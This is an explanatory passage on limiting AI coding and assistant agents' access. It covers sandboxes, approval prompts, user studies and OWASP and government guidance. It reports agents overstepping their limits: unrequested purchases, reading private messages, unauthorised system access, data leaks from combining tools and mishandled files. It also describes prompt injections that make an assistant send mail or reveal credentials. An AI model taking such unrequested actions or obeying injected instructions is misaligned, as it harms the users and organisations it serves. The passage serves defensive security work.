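The developer asked for both copying and publishing, and neither is dangerous alone. A fixed policy that allows both also allows the leak. A sandbox without network access would prevent the leak, but the developer couldn't publish anything. Adam and colleagues say that users are "sure to disable" such a sandbox quickly.

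The researchers tested this leak and two other scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful version. A sandbox with one fixed policy handled three of the six cases correctly, no better than having no protection. It blocked a settings change that the user wanted and missed two leaks.

The researchers' own system got all six right. It analyses each tool's code in advance to find out what the tool can do, then applies a separate policy to every call. In the GitHub case, it can hide the file with the key and publish the rest of the project. But for the test, the researchers assumed that something else would supply the right policy for each call, which is itself a hard problem. Developers would also have to modify their tools.

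The paper doesn't measure how often users disable network sandboxes. Anthropic's data on approval prompts offers indirect support, since it shows that people remove protections that interrupt their work. Users start 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions with the prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point either done this or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

The argument is strong for coding agents, which need the network to download libraries and publish code, but much weaker for a rewriting tool. If the model runs on the user's device, blocking the network doesn't interrupt rewriting, so the user has no reason to unblock it. The model also has no tools to combine. Adam and colleagues themselves say that traditional techniques are good at enforcing fixed policies. Their example is a library that makes no system calls, reads only its input and writes only to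 a limited output area, which nearly describes the rewriting worker.

Two features that are fairly safe alone, such as opening documents and searching the web, can leak data when combined, so a developer should review each new feature together with all the existing ones.

### Approval prompts

A developer can also grant broad access and have the software ask the user before each action, but this is a weaker safeguard than it seems because people approve most of the requests they see.

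Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

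Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands but let 116 through. Anthropic sells the product and designed the test, and the testers weren't risking their own code. Even so, a refusal rate of 5% is far too low for a control that is supposed to prevent disasters.

People without a software background did better in an independently funded experiment, though not well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the unrequested ones.

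Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and they usually said yes when asked. About 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in this group. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison wasn't fully random, but the rules clearly gave less protection than one might expect.

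In a third group, a model reviewed the actions first. It correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to users, but they still approved 46.1% of them. Better detection helps little if the final decision is left to users who approve actions out of habit.

Many software practitioners admit that they don't always read permission requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by university researchers in which 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

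Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. This makes sense if the worry is deleted files, but read-only access doesn't prevent theft if the agent can also send out what it reads.

Prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

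Some products still rely heavily on this kind of review. *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* explains that GitLab's coding agents can run on the user's computer without isolation. Their file operations are limited to the project's files, but their shell commands can reach any file. GitLab tells users to review each tool call carefully and recommends running the agents in an isolated container.

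Asking users to make fewer, larger decisions may work better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may be unrelated to safety, but users are evidently reading the plans. For the 200-file job, a rewriting tool should therefore ask for permission once, before it starts, and state which folder it will read and where it will put the copies.

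### What security bodies recommend

OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for the weakness that lets a model's mistaken or manipulated output cause damage. It attributes the weakness to too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. In its example, an assistant summarises a user's mail through a plugin that can also send mail, so a prompt injection could make the assistant send messages. The developer could use a plugin that only reads mail, ask the mail service for read-only permission, or require the user to press "send" on every message. The first two are more dependable, given the evidence on approval prompts.

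OWASP also says that a system that doesn't need to fetch web pages shouldn't offer the model a tool for it.

In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten biggest risks for applications built on language models. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and prompt injection stayed first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection wouldn't make the list based on recorded incidents alone. It attributes the low count to security teams' efforts to stop such attacks, but the experts who rank the risks may also be overestimating this one. OWASP advises developers to assume that an injection will eventually succeed and to limit what the model can do when it does.

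Government agencies are more cautious still. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. It says organisations should, for now, use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice.

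The joint guidance also says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. For repetitive work, it suggests considering alternatives to an agent that may be less risky. The loop that rewrites 200 files is one such alternative. FINOS's *Least Privilege for Plugins*, a control for financial companies, requires every tool a model calls to run with only the privileges its function needs.

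The six agencies recommend starting with little access and expanding it in stages. Suppose customer service staff repeatedly paste the same customer's history into the rewriting tool. The developer could let the host program fetch that customer's record by account number and add it to the input, giving the model a paragraph of background without a new tool. Since details from the record could end up in a reply, the host program should fetch only the fields the staff need.

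Many organisations expand access much faster than this. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In the survey, 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how their AI systems access data, only 49% could audit every action an agent takes. Most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter named defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than for any other control.

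An older survey, conducted in 2025 by Dimensional Research for SailPoint, which sells access-management software, found that broad access was already causing trouble. According to Identra's *What is excessive agency?*, 80% of companies said their agents had taken unintended actions, 39% said agents had accessed systems without authorisation, and 23% said somebody had tricked an agent into revealing credentials. These figures count companies with at least one such event, so they don't show how often these events happened.

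An executive at Illumio, quoted by Zorz, says companies don't set limits earlier because it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do. He says they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells security software, so it has an interest in the subject. The developer of a rewriting tool can define the tool's job on the first day, and anyone who later requests more access then has to justify it.
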